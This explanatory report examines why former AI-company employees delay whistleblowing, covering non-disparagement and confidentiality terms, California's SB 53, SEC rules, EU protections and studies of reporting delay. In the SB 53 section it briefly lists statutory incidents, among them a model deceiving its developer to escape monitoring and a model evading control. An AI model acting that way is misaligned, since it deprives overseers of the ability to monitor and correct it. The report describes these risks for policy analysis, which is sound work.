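When OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses, it left its confidentiality agreements in place. Kokotajlo said in May 2024 that he was "still not completely free to speak", because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined. Nearly every technology company imposes them, and they usually outlast the job.

A non-disparagement clause blocks critical opinions, while a confidentiality agreement blocks the details that would let anyone check them. If the hypothetical Ruth has signed only a confidentiality agreement, she can post on the day she resigns that she no longer trusts her employer's testing, but she cannot safely name the model or the missing test. She can either speak promptly but vaguely, or take longer to find a lawful way to be specific.

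The former OpenAI employee at METR thought that confidentiality held back more criticism than non-disparagement did. Most of what an insider knows comes from inside the company, so a confidentiality agreement already covers it. A non-disparagement clause adds restrictions only on criticism based on public information. The former employee also mentioned pressures outside any contract, such as the fear that a company would become less willing to collaborate or would make life harder for friends who still worked there.

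Others think people exaggerate what confidentiality agreements forbid. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's equity had signed at least three with OpenAI, including one to attend an event and one to give a talk, and pointed out that they did not stop anyone from discussing information they had learned elsewhere. Another replied that most people are not comfortable working out what they are allowed to say, so they say almost nothing. Both can be right, because someone who cannot afford legal advice may avoid saying things that even a narrow agreement allows.

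Exit agreements make vague warnings harder to interpret. When the thirteen employees published their letter in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that they called the company reckless without "offering many details". In the letter, the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, which could explain the lack of detail. But a person who had no details to offer could give the same explanation. Vagueness from a former insider is therefore weak evidence either way, and an observer learns more by asking whether the person has offered the details to someone who may lawfully receive them, such as a regulator.

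### Sign, refuse or wait

An employee leaving under terms like OpenAI's old ones had three options. Some invented numbers illustrate how the terms affected whether and when they spoke.

Omar and Lena leave the same company on the same day. Each has vested shares worth $1,000,000 and 60 days to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that the company will actually cancel the shares of anyone who refuses to sign. Omar would give up $300,000 to stay free to criticise the company, and Lena would give up $800,000.

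If either signs, they keep $1,000,000 and lose the freedom. If either refuses, they keep the freedom and have a 40% chance of keeping the shares, which is worth $400,000 on average. Refusing is therefore better only for someone who values the freedom at more than $600,000:

value of freedom > chance of losing the shares × value of the shares

Omar and Lena can also wait to decide. Suppose waiting would cost each of them $10,000 in legal fees, and each sees a 20% chance that the company will drop the clause before day 60, perhaps because a newspaper finds out. If it does, they keep both their shares and their freedom to criticize the company. Otherwise, Omar signs on the last day and Lena refuses.

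| Choice | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Sign at once | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Refuse at once | $700,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Wait, then decide | $1,050,000 | $1,310,000 |

Lena and Omar both do best by waiting. For two months nobody can tell them apart, although Lena cares a great deal about speaking and Omar will probably end up signing. If the company doesn't change its position, Lena speaks on day 60 and a critic asks why she waited so long.

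If the deadline is seven days and the chance that the company will give way in that time is only 1%, waiting is worth $993,000 to Omar and $1,196,000 to Lena. Omar now does better to sign immediately, and Lena to refuse immediately. A short deadline leads the few people determined to speak to do so sooner, and commits everyone else to silence before they have had time to get advice.

The figures count every dollar equally, which is unrealistic when the shares are most of what a person owns. Economists often assume that people care about proportional changes in their wealth (logarithmic utility). Kokotajlo's units were about 85% of his family's wealth. Under logarithmic utility, a 60% risk of losing them is as bad as a certain loss of 68% of the family's wealth, although the average loss is only 51%. The same contract therefore puts more pressure on a young researcher whose savings are all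 in company shares than on a rich founder.

Even after Lena refuses, she may have a reason to delay. Suppose the company lets her keep her shares, the next tender offer is five months away, and she sees a 10% chance of being excluded from it if she criticises the company before then. Speaking now would cost her $100,000 on average, so she will wait until the sale unless speaking five months sooner is worth more to her than that. Shares can still tie people to a company long after they leave it. In *‘I’m just stuck’*, Roytburg (2026) described a former OpenAI researcher who held $700,000 of equity that he considered overvalued.

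### Anthropic's terms, and what the companies promise now

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Public discussion of them began in July 2024. AIWI reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded on LessWrong that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

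Permission to disclose the agreement dealt with the problem that had made OpenAI's former staff so hard to interpret. The promise not to enforce it covered only safety concerns, so a former employee who wanted to complain about pay or a bad manager could not be sure of being protected. 1 June was nine days after OpenAI's letters, so the scandal there probably prompted the change.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, now grades companies on such terms in its AI Safety Index. AIWI summarised the January 2026 edition:

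| Company | Score out of 10 for protecting safety disclosures from its own secrecy and non-disparagement terms |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 |
| OpenAI | 7 |
| Google | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | 0 |

Anthropic earned full marks for stating explicitly that neither kind of agreement can prevent an employee from reporting a safety concern. A company that scored zero has published no such protection, and outsiders cannot tell whether its contracts are harsh or mild.

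OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI worried that the protection might be voluntary and so unenforceable in court. Departures since then suggest that former employees are freer to criticise the company than they were. Miles Brundage, Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson all did so within weeks of leaving, though none of them has published the exit papers they signed or declined.

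### A contract from 2017 and a book in 2025

Companies can remove a clause from new exit agreements and still enforce it against former employees who already signed. Facebook, now Meta, fired Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy, in 2017, and she signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir in which she accused Meta's leaders of misconduct and of courting the Chinese government.

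Meta called the book false and defamatory and took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court. The day after publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and to stop its further publication as far as she could. He found that Meta would probably show that she had broken the severance agreement. He did not decide whether the book was true, because the contract made no exception for true statements. The order did not bind her publisher, which kept selling the book, and the book became a bestseller. In April 2025 she testified about Meta before a US Senate subcommittee.

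Wynn-Williams published almost eight years after her departure, a longer delay than any in the table of AI cases. The clause may explain part of it, but it was still in force when she published, so something else must have changed, such as her willingness to take the risk. From March 2025, the arbitration order also kept her from promoting the book or answering Meta's attacks on it in interviews, although readers could still buy it. An observer who didn't know about the order might have thought she was avoiding questions.

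### Why companies want these clauses

Companies most often use non-disparagement clauses to settle disputes. An employee threatens to sue over a dismissal, and the company pays to settle. It will pay more if she also agrees not to criticize it publicly. She gets compensation without a trial and, if the promise is mutual, some protection against what a former boss might say about her.

OpenAI's standard exit agreement offered departing employees only what they had already earned. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, described being offered something more. By his account, the company dismissed him just before his equity began to vest and offered him equity worth nearly $1 million if he signed. He refused. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi acknowledged that this was at least payment for a signature, but suspected that OpenAI had timed the dismissal to gain leverage.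 OpenAI had not publicly responded to Aschenbrenner's account at the time.

Companies also need to protect secrets, and some of their critics agree. The signatories of the June 2024 letter accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, and Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too poorly against foreign spies. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, told the signatories that disclosing a leading laboratory's confidential information "can be outright dangerous" even when the person means well. He thought they should have asked only for the freedom to discuss risk without confidential material. This is a serious argument for confidentiality agreements, but it doesn't support banning criticism that reveals no secrets.

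The last reason companies use non-disparagement clauses is to protect themselves from unfair attacks. A company can sue over a false statement of fact, but lawsuits are slow, and a court can't test whether an insult such as "the place is run like a cult" is true. The company may also be unable to defend itself without exposing private personnel records. A non-disparagement clause easily prevents such attacks, but it also prevents fair criticism, and the company decides which speakers to pursue. A clause that covered only statements the speaker knew to be false would prevent lies while still allowing fair criticism.

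## What does the law allow, and what deadlines does it set?

A former employee who has signed no exit agreement can still get into legal trouble by speaking publicly. In the United States, whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to an official or a manager, not people who talk to a newspaper. The European Union also protects public disclosures, but usually only after the person has reported to an authority and waited months for a result.

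### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to be open about how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects some employees who report problems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Ziosi (2026) noted in *Trust but Verify* that the law had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, though California officials were still deciding how to apply it. A week later, on 17 November, Moses (2026) listed it among California's current laws in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, but a federal task force is targeting the state's AI legislation.

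The strongest protections go to a "covered employee", defined in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths from loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that a court could read the definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Early drafts also covered contractors and board members. Lawmakers removed both groups in the first days of September 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

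SB 53's definition of "covered employee" does not mention former employees. An employee who is fired for reporting a danger can still bring a claim after leaving. Someone who first reports after leaving is in a weaker position. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop a "covered employee" from reporting, but a company could argue that she is no longer an employee. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, helps a little. According to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), a new employer may not punish a person for a protected report made in an earlier job.

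One of the two kinds of problem a covered employee may report is a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short, and that a model that killed hundreds of people in separate incidents might never meet the test.

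The other kind is a violation of SB 53 itself, which will probably matter more often. A large developer must follow its published safety framework and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee, covered or not, may report a violation to a government agency under the general law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that ordinary whistleblower law did little for the people who signed the June 2024 open letter, because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. Now, if a company skips a test it committed to in its framework, an employee can report that as a violation of the law.

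SB 53 protects a covered employee who goes to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It offers no explicit protection for going to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

California law protects some public disclosures. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects an employee who gives evidence of lawbreaking to a public body holding a hearing, and legislative hearings are usually open. Another section, summarised in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, forbids employers to punish employees for disclosing information about their working conditions. An employee who tells a reporter about sixteen-hour days therefore has stronger legal protection than one who tells a reporter about a skipped safety test.

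SB 53 gives employees a reason to try the company first. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. But the law sets no deadline for the company to finish investigating or for the Attorney General to respond, so an employee could receive updates for a year and still not know whether she had waited long enough.

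She may also be unable to prove that she waited. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, and the Attorney General will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

### The SEC's rules on silence, delay and the press

The SEC takes reports of possible securities violations, so evidence that a model is dangerous is not enough. The hypothetical Ruth, who discovered a missing safety test, would need evidence, for example, that her employer misled investors about its testing. If a case succeeds and the penalties exceed $1 million, the SEC can pay the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. The conditions for an award affect when people report.

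The SEC rule at issue in the 2024 complaint about OpenAI prohibits "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" to stop someone from talking to the agency's staff, as quoted in National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024). The rule makes an exception for some information obtained through legal representation. The SEC reads the rule broadly. In one case, it objected to an employer that gave separation pay only to people who attested that they had filed no complaint with a federal agency (National Law Review, 2023). Some lawyers doubt that the SEC had the authority to make the rule, but a federal court in New York rejected that argument.

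The rule removes a reason to delay a report to the SEC, but it does not cover giving the same information to a newspaper. A person may therefore be free to talk to the regulator on the day she leaves and still have a contractual reason to stay silent in public.

A second rule lets an employee report to her company first without losing her place in the queue for an SEC award. If she gives the SEC the same information within 120 days of her internal report, the SEC treats it as received on the day she reported internally. The rule is in eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. Ruth told her manager on 17 March 2025, so she had until 15 July 2025 to go to the SEC. If a colleague had gone to the SEC in May, Ruth would still have counted as first.

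To qualify for an award, directors, compliance officers and internal auditors must generally wait at least 120 days before taking information they obtained through those roles to the SEC. The period runs from when they reported the information internally, or from when they received it in circumstances showing that the company's responsible officers already knew. They can go sooner if they reasonably believe that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to investors or the company, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. Alston & Bird (2021) described three awards to compliance staff who had waited the 120 days. An engineer who waits that long, by contrast, can lose her place in the queue.

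The SEC may also reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and has done so repeatedly. It considers whether the whistleblower knew the facts but let the violation continue, whether she came forward only after hearing about an investigation, and whether she had a legitimate reason to wait. According to the Federal Register's *Securities Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2011), using the company's internal reporting system can increase an award, and interfering with that system can reduce one.

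Going to the media first does not automatically disqualify a former employee from an SEC whistleblower award. Information that comes only from news reports normally doesn't qualify, unless the former employee was the reporters' source. Even then, the award must result from information that she gave to the SEC.

The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2025) denied an award to a claimant who had spoken to a journalist before writing to the SEC. The journalist passed information to another federal agency, but by the time the claimant wrote to the SEC, its staff had been looking into the conduct for eight months. The claimant argued that the journalist had acted as a representative and asked the SEC to excuse the delay. The SEC held that telling a reporter did not start the 120-day period. The claim was also seriously weak because the information included little about the company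 and did not concern the country where the violations took place. A source who goes to the media first with better evidence might do better, but only by also going to the SEC promptly.

The order of events also matters for protection against retaliation. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the award programme, lets whistleblowers sue an employer that retaliates. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who gives an interview, loses her job and only then writes to the SEC has no Dodd-Frank claim over the dismissal.

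### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create a federal whistleblower law specifically for people in AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with supporters from both parties on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee, as U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

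The bill would settle some questions that SB 53 leaves open. It explicitly protects former employees and independent contractors. They could report violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, without showing that 50 people might be hurt. They could report to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no provision on going to the press. In their paper of the same name, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call on Congress to add one for cases where official channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. They acknowledge that this would be unprecedented in the United States.

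They also object to wording under which a danger would count only if the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to it. They worry that an employer could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. The wording could also delay reports. An employee who has just noticed a danger can't yet know whether the company will respond appropriately, so a cautious lawyer might advise her to wait.

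In October 2026, three House members introduced another bill, this one to protect people who report wrongdoing at current or former workplaces that the Federal Trade Commission oversees. They announced it when a film about the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen reached cinemas, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

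### When EU law protects going public

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it covers. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended that protection to breaches of the Act. The Directive covers former workers and contractors as well as current staff. Each member state has its own version, so details vary.

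A person who goes public keeps the Directive's protection in any of these situations:

- She has already reported to a public authority, whether or not she told her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

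Telling only the employer is not enough for the first route. An employer has up to seven days to acknowledge a report, and then three months to give feedback. A public authority has three months, or six in justified cases. Someone who reports to her employer and then to an authority could wait nine months before she may safely speak to a journalist.

The exception for imminent danger seems to suit AI, since many insiders fear irreversible damage. But an insider has to decide for herself whether her grounds are reasonable, and a court may later disagree. She must also have a breach to report. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so a skipped evaluation could qualify. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter would not, because it identifies no breach. Under SB 53, by contrast, a covered employee can report a catastrophic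 danger even if it breaks no law.

### Defamation, trade secrets and dismissal

A company can sue a former employee for defamation over a false statement of fact that damages its reputation. Truth is a defence, and American courts give opinions wide protection, so a warning is legally safer than a factual allegation. A claim such as "They never ran the March test" could lead to a lawsuit, which is expensive even for someone who wins. A careful person will therefore want documents that support the claim before she makes it.

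Those documents may contain trade secrets. California's general whistleblower law does not stop an employer from acting against employees who violate trade secret confidentiality. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal, but not giving the document to a reporter. Ruth could therefore lawfully send the test log to the Attorney General and refuse to show it to a newspaper in the same week, and readers might take her refusal as a sign that she has no log.

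The EU Directive goes further by shielding a person from liability for defamation or for revealing trade secrets if her public disclosure met the conditions and she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

Current staff can also lose their jobs. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than most employment claims. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the state penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every eleven minutes. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a lawsuit by the whistleblower could be a better deterrent, since a court can award damages and order the company to stop.

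None of this helps an employee fired for giving an interview that no statute protects. Resigning first is often the safest course for someone determined to talk to the press, which may be one reason so many of the people who criticised AI companies did so within days of leaving.

### Deadlines for suing over retaliation

A person who believes her employer punished her for reporting has a limited time to act.

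| Type of claim | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Complaint to California's Labor Commissioner | One year from the retaliation, in most cases |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud | 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning of it |
| Dodd-Frank Act, for people who reported to the SEC | Six years from the retaliation or three from learning the key facts, and never more than ten |
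| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Six years from the retaliation or three from learning the key facts, whichever is later, and never more than ten |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Set by each member state |

Former employees may use the California procedure, as the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints* confirms. Someone who misses the deadline may still be able to file a private lawsuit, according to the department's *How to file a retaliation/discrimination complaint* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised SB 53 for not containing a proper time limit of its own.

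Because of these deadlines, an allegation can become public on a date the person would not otherwise have chosen. A lawsuit is normally a public document, and in it the employee has to describe what they reported to show why the employer retaliated. For example, an engineer fired by a listed company on 15 October 2026 has until 13 April 2027 to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. If her account becomes public that April, the 180-day limit may explain the timing better than any event at the company. The former xAI engineer who sued in June 2026 made his allegations through a claim about his own dismissal.

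The time limits start when the retaliation occurs, so they don't apply to someone who resigned on good terms and has faced no retaliation since. A legal deadline therefore can't explain why that person spoke when she did.

### One allegation in two places

Suppose that on 1 September 2026, under the laws now in force, Ruth learns that her employer, a large developer, released a model without a safety test it had promised in its published framework. She is a covered employee, and she reports the problem through the company's internal channel on 8 September. She works either in California or in an EU state that has adopted the Directive's time limits unchanged. In the EU case, the missing test also breaches the AI Act.

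| Step | California | EU state |
|---|---|---|
| Company's first response due | About 8 October 2026 (monthly update) | 15 September 2026 (acknowledgement) |
| Company's feedback due | No final date | 15 December 2026 |
| Ruth reports to an authority | 15 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| Authority's acknowledgement due | No date set | 22 December 2026 |
| Authority's feedback due | No date set | 22 March 2027, or 22 June 2027 in a justified case |
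| Whistleblower law protects telling the press | Never | From the next day, if nobody has taken appropriate action |

The EU dates assume that everyone replies on the last permitted day and that the authority's period runs from its acknowledgement. On that schedule, the earliest Ruth can safely go to a newspaper is 23 March 2027 (203 days after her discovery) or 23 June (295 days). If she skips the internal report and writes to the authority on 8 September 2026, the earliest date is 16 December (106 days). If she has good reason to think the model poses an imminent danger, she can go public on 1 September.

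The authority might also open a serious investigation in February. That would probably count as appropriate action, so Ruth could lose the first route to publication.

In California she could report to the Attorney General on 1 September, without waiting for anyone. If she also believes the company misled investors, she has until 6 January 2027 to tell the SEC and have her report treated as if she had made it on the day she reported internally. SB 53 does not protect her for giving a newspaper interview on any of these dates. She can still lawfully publish in either September or March if what she says is true, reveals no trade secret and breaks no valid contract. Waiting gives her time to resign, consult a lawyer and work out which details she can leave out.

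## What do whistleblower studies show about delay?

Most research on delay concerns fraud, harassment and safety hazards, because companies and regulators keep records of reports about them. Researchers can learn a fair amount from these records about how long people wait and why, but much less about whether late reports are less likely to be true.

### How long do people wait?

The largest dataset comes from NAVEX, a company that runs reporting systems for employers. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX calculated the median number of days between incident and report at each organisation, and the median of those figures was eight days, the same as in the two previous years. The delay varied with the type of misconduct.

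| Type of report | Typical organisation | Slowest quarter of organisations | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 15 days | 47 days or more | 151 days or more |
| Misuse of company assets | 9 days | 29 days or more | 67 days or more |
| Business integrity, such as bribery or conflicts of interest | 8 days | 22 days or more | 57 days or more |
| Workplace conduct, such as harassment | 8 days | 19 days or more | 52 days or more |
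| Environment, health and safety | 5 days | 12 days or more | 37 days or more |

A minority of reports come very late. When NAVEX used each organisation's mean instead of its median, the typical gap between incident and report rose to 24 days, because a few very old incidents can raise a mean a lot.

Not all of this time is hesitation, because NAVEX counts from the incident, and an employee may not notice a false entry in the accounts until weeks after somebody made it. NAVEX's *When do people actually decide to make an internal report?* adds that accounting problems are hard to confirm, while bullying makes people angry enough to report it quickly. The hypothetical Ruth told her manager about the missing safety test 14 days after she learned of it, which is about normal for an accounting report.

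All these reports went to the employer. People can take years to report to a regulator. In 2021 the SEC paid $26 million to someone who had waited more than five years, according to the law firm Willkie (2021). ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) described a study of 148 whistleblowing cases in which 135 of the whistleblowers spoke up after a regulator had begun an inquiry. An inquiry may reassure people that somebody will act on what they know, or frighten those who took part in the wrongdoing into coming forward. Some of the 135 may have complained to their employers long before.

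### Why do they wait?

The best-known paper on why whistleblowers delay is *Why Whistleblowers Wait*, which the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers, published in February 2016. It drew on the group's work with more than 8,000 whistleblowers since 1977 and on a survey with 1,366 responses. *Newly Released Government Accountability Project White Paper Responds To Security And Exchange*, a summary by the law firm Constantine Cannon, lists the main reasons the paper found for delay: fear of retaliation, fear that reporting would achieve nothing, a wish to confirm the suspicion, a need to understand how far the wrongdoing went, and time spent weighing the risks.

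The Government Accountability Project was also trying to change SEC policy. It wanted the SEC to presume that a report was timely unless the agency found "deliberate delay". In late 2015 the SEC had reduced an award because the whistleblower delayed reporting. The SEC had softened earlier cuts for delay because those delays began before the award programme existed, but this time the whole delay came afterwards, as Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Reduces Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Award for Unreasonable Delay* explained.

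Its list of reasons is believable, and other research supports most of it. Its claim that whistleblowers do not delay strategically is harder to accept on this evidence. The survey's respondents were whistleblowers, their lawyers and organisations that support them, and anyone who had held back in the hope of a bigger award had little reason to admit it.

#### Trying the employer first

Most people who eventually go to the authorities have already complained at work. This is one cause of delay, and it is easier to document because it leaves records.

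The figure that advocates quote most often comes from an advocacy group, the National Whistleblowers Center. Its *Impact of Qui Tam Laws on Internal Compliance* (2010) examined court decisions from 2007 to 2010 in False Claims Act cases where an employee had also claimed retaliation. The Act is a US law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of what the government recovers. The Center found 128 such decisions and excluded 21 as unclear or irrelevant. In 96 of the remaining 107 (89.7%), the employee had first reported the problem to a supervisor or a compliance department.

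The National Whistleblowers Center wrote the report to persuade the SEC not to require internal reporting for an award. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, objected that the method was circular, since an employee claiming retaliation must have done something such as reporting internally. The Center replied in its *Comments and Legal Guidance Concerning Proposed Rule 240.21F-8* (2011) that the law did not require an internal report, and that courts had often refused to protect people who complained only to their employer.

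That reply deals with the legal point, but the sample still has a problem. An employee who reported to the government without her employer finding out had no retaliation to sue over, so she would not appear among the 107 cases. The true share of people who went to their employer first is therefore probably somewhat lower than 89.7%.

Two other studies suggest that it is not much lower. In a survey of employees in general by the Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit, 84% of those who had reported misconduct to outsiders had first tried their company's own procedures, according to Davis Polk's *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct*. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) draws on interviews with 26 people whose False Claims Act cases against drug companies had ended in settlements.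 Of the 22 who had worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally.

Four of the 22 employees in this last study did not report internally first. The National Whistleblowers Center misread the study in citing it as evidence that everyone who could report internally had done so. The Center took those four to be outsiders, but the study counted its four outsiders separately from the employees.

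Internal complaints are rarely quick. For *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell surveyed 92 whistleblowers who had left their roles because they spoke up. Ninety per cent had raised their concerns more than twice, and 87% had raised them with more than one recipient. One of the drug company employees told Kesselheim and colleagues that he went to the head of his department, two national directors, an executive vice president, and finally the chief executive, the chief medical officer and the president. Twelve of the 22 employees said that managers dismissed their complaints and told them to do as instructed.

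Eight or nine in ten people who go to the press or a regulator complain internally first. So when one of them says she spent the first months doing this, her account is easy to believe even before an observer sees the emails, though it is still worth asking for them.

#### What speaking up costs

People who fear the consequences of reporting have good reason to. In the drug company study, 18 of the 22 employees said their company pressured them after they complained. At least eight described devastating financial losses, and one lost his house, his cars and his retirement savings. Only two of the 22 still worked in the pharmaceutical industry after their cases ended. The cases took an average of 4.9 years from filing to closure.

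All 26 interviewees received money in the end, with a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees. Most thought it a small return for the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. The researchers interviewed only people who won, and those whose cases failed probably fared worse.

Whistleblowers surveyed by Kenny and colleagues lost an average of about £217,000 each, and 40% spent more than 1,000 hours on their disclosure, about six months of full-time work. The researchers recruited mainly through advocacy groups, including the Government Accountability Project, and excluded anyone who had reported wrongdoing and kept the same job. Their figures therefore show how much people lose when whistleblowing goes badly, but not how often it goes badly.

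A person deciding whether to report does not know how likely it is to go badly, and will have heard mostly about cases where it did. In *Trust @Work* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 Americans by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, a third said that fear of negative consequences would prevent them from reporting problems at work. Such fear keeps some people silent permanently and delays others until they have found a new job, hired a lawyer or saved some money.

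Fear also makes people collect more evidence. A manager can start asking questions based on a suspicion, but a regulator needs something closer to proof. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) points out that gathering evidence for an outside report therefore takes longer. Two people who discover the same fraud on the same day may report it months apart because only one of them trusts her manager.

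### Do some people wait for a larger reward?

Business groups have long suspected that rewards tempt people to let a fraud grow. The SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million, and the awards grow with the penalties, so a whistleblower could in principle gain by waiting.

Scheetz and Wall (2019), in *Making Crime Pay*, tested this in three stages.

1. **An experiment on office workers and managers.** Participants read about a fraud at work and said when they would report it to an outside authority. The researchers varied whether the fraud was above or below $1 million, and whether participants were aware of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that created the SEC's awards. They predicted that people who knew about the law would be less inclined to delay, and that people would report a larger fraud sooner.
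2. **Open-ended interviews.** Awareness of the law seemed to have made people more inclined to delay, the opposite of the first prediction, so the researchers asked people how they understood it. Many were confused about whether the $1 million threshold applied to the size of the fraud or to the penalties, even with the text of the law in front of them.
3. **An experiment on accountants.** Accountants are more likely than most people to come across this kind of fraud and to know the law. The researchers gave some of them a clear explanation of the award rules to see whether it affected their intentions, and asked where they would report first.

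Scheetz and Wall concluded that managers may hold back a report when the fraud is too small to earn an award, allowing it to grow. The accountants were more cautious and wanted to see first whether internal reporting worked. Sixteen participants said they would never report, apparently because they feared retaliation or losing their jobs.

The confusion in the interviews could by itself cause delay. Suppose a company has gained $700,000 by misleading investors. An employee who thinks the fraud must exceed $1 million might wait for it to grow. But the SEC can order the company to repay the $700,000 and also fine it, say, $400,000, for a total of $1.1 million. That is already enough to qualify her for an award of between $110,000 and $330,000. She would not need to wait, and the SEC could cut her award if she did.

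Another experiment, by Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, had a similar result. According to *Financial Awards Can Actually Discourage Whistleblowers* (Hellegaard, 2017), participants who included auditors and accountants read about an employee who had discovered a superior's fraud, and judged how likely the employee was to report it. When a reward existed but the fraud was too small to qualify, they thought the employee was less likely to report promptly and more likely to delay strategically. Wainberg's explanation was that mentioning money turns a moral question into a calculation of costs and benefits. An advantage of the design is that people may be franker about what somebody else would do than about what they would do themselves.

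At least one case fits the suspicion that whistleblowers delay to increase their reward. Scheetz and Wall describe a False Claims Act whistleblower who first contacted lawyers in 1987, when the damages stood at $13.1 million, and filed suit in 1990, when they had reached $41.5 million. He received 22.5% of the $59.5 million settlement, or about $13.4 million, which was more than the total damages in 1987. Waiting increased his reward, but the figures don't establish that this was why he waited. He could have spent those three years building a case.

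All 26 people in the drug company study said the reward had not motivated them, and only six had set out to bring a False Claims Act case. The rest came to it through family, friends or a lawyer they had hired for something else. The interviewees had been through real cases, whereas participants in an experiment risk nothing by saying they would wait. But the interviewees also had reputations to protect. The experiments are good evidence that the temptation to wait exists, but nobody has shown how often real whistleblowers give in to it.

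Employees who own part of the company have another reason to consider when to report wrongdoing. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft paper by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, describes a 211-participant experiment on stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The experiment varied whether the options would vest soon or much later, and whether the share price was high enough to make them worth using. Among people whose options would vest soon, those with valuable options were more willing to report fraud than those with worthless ones.

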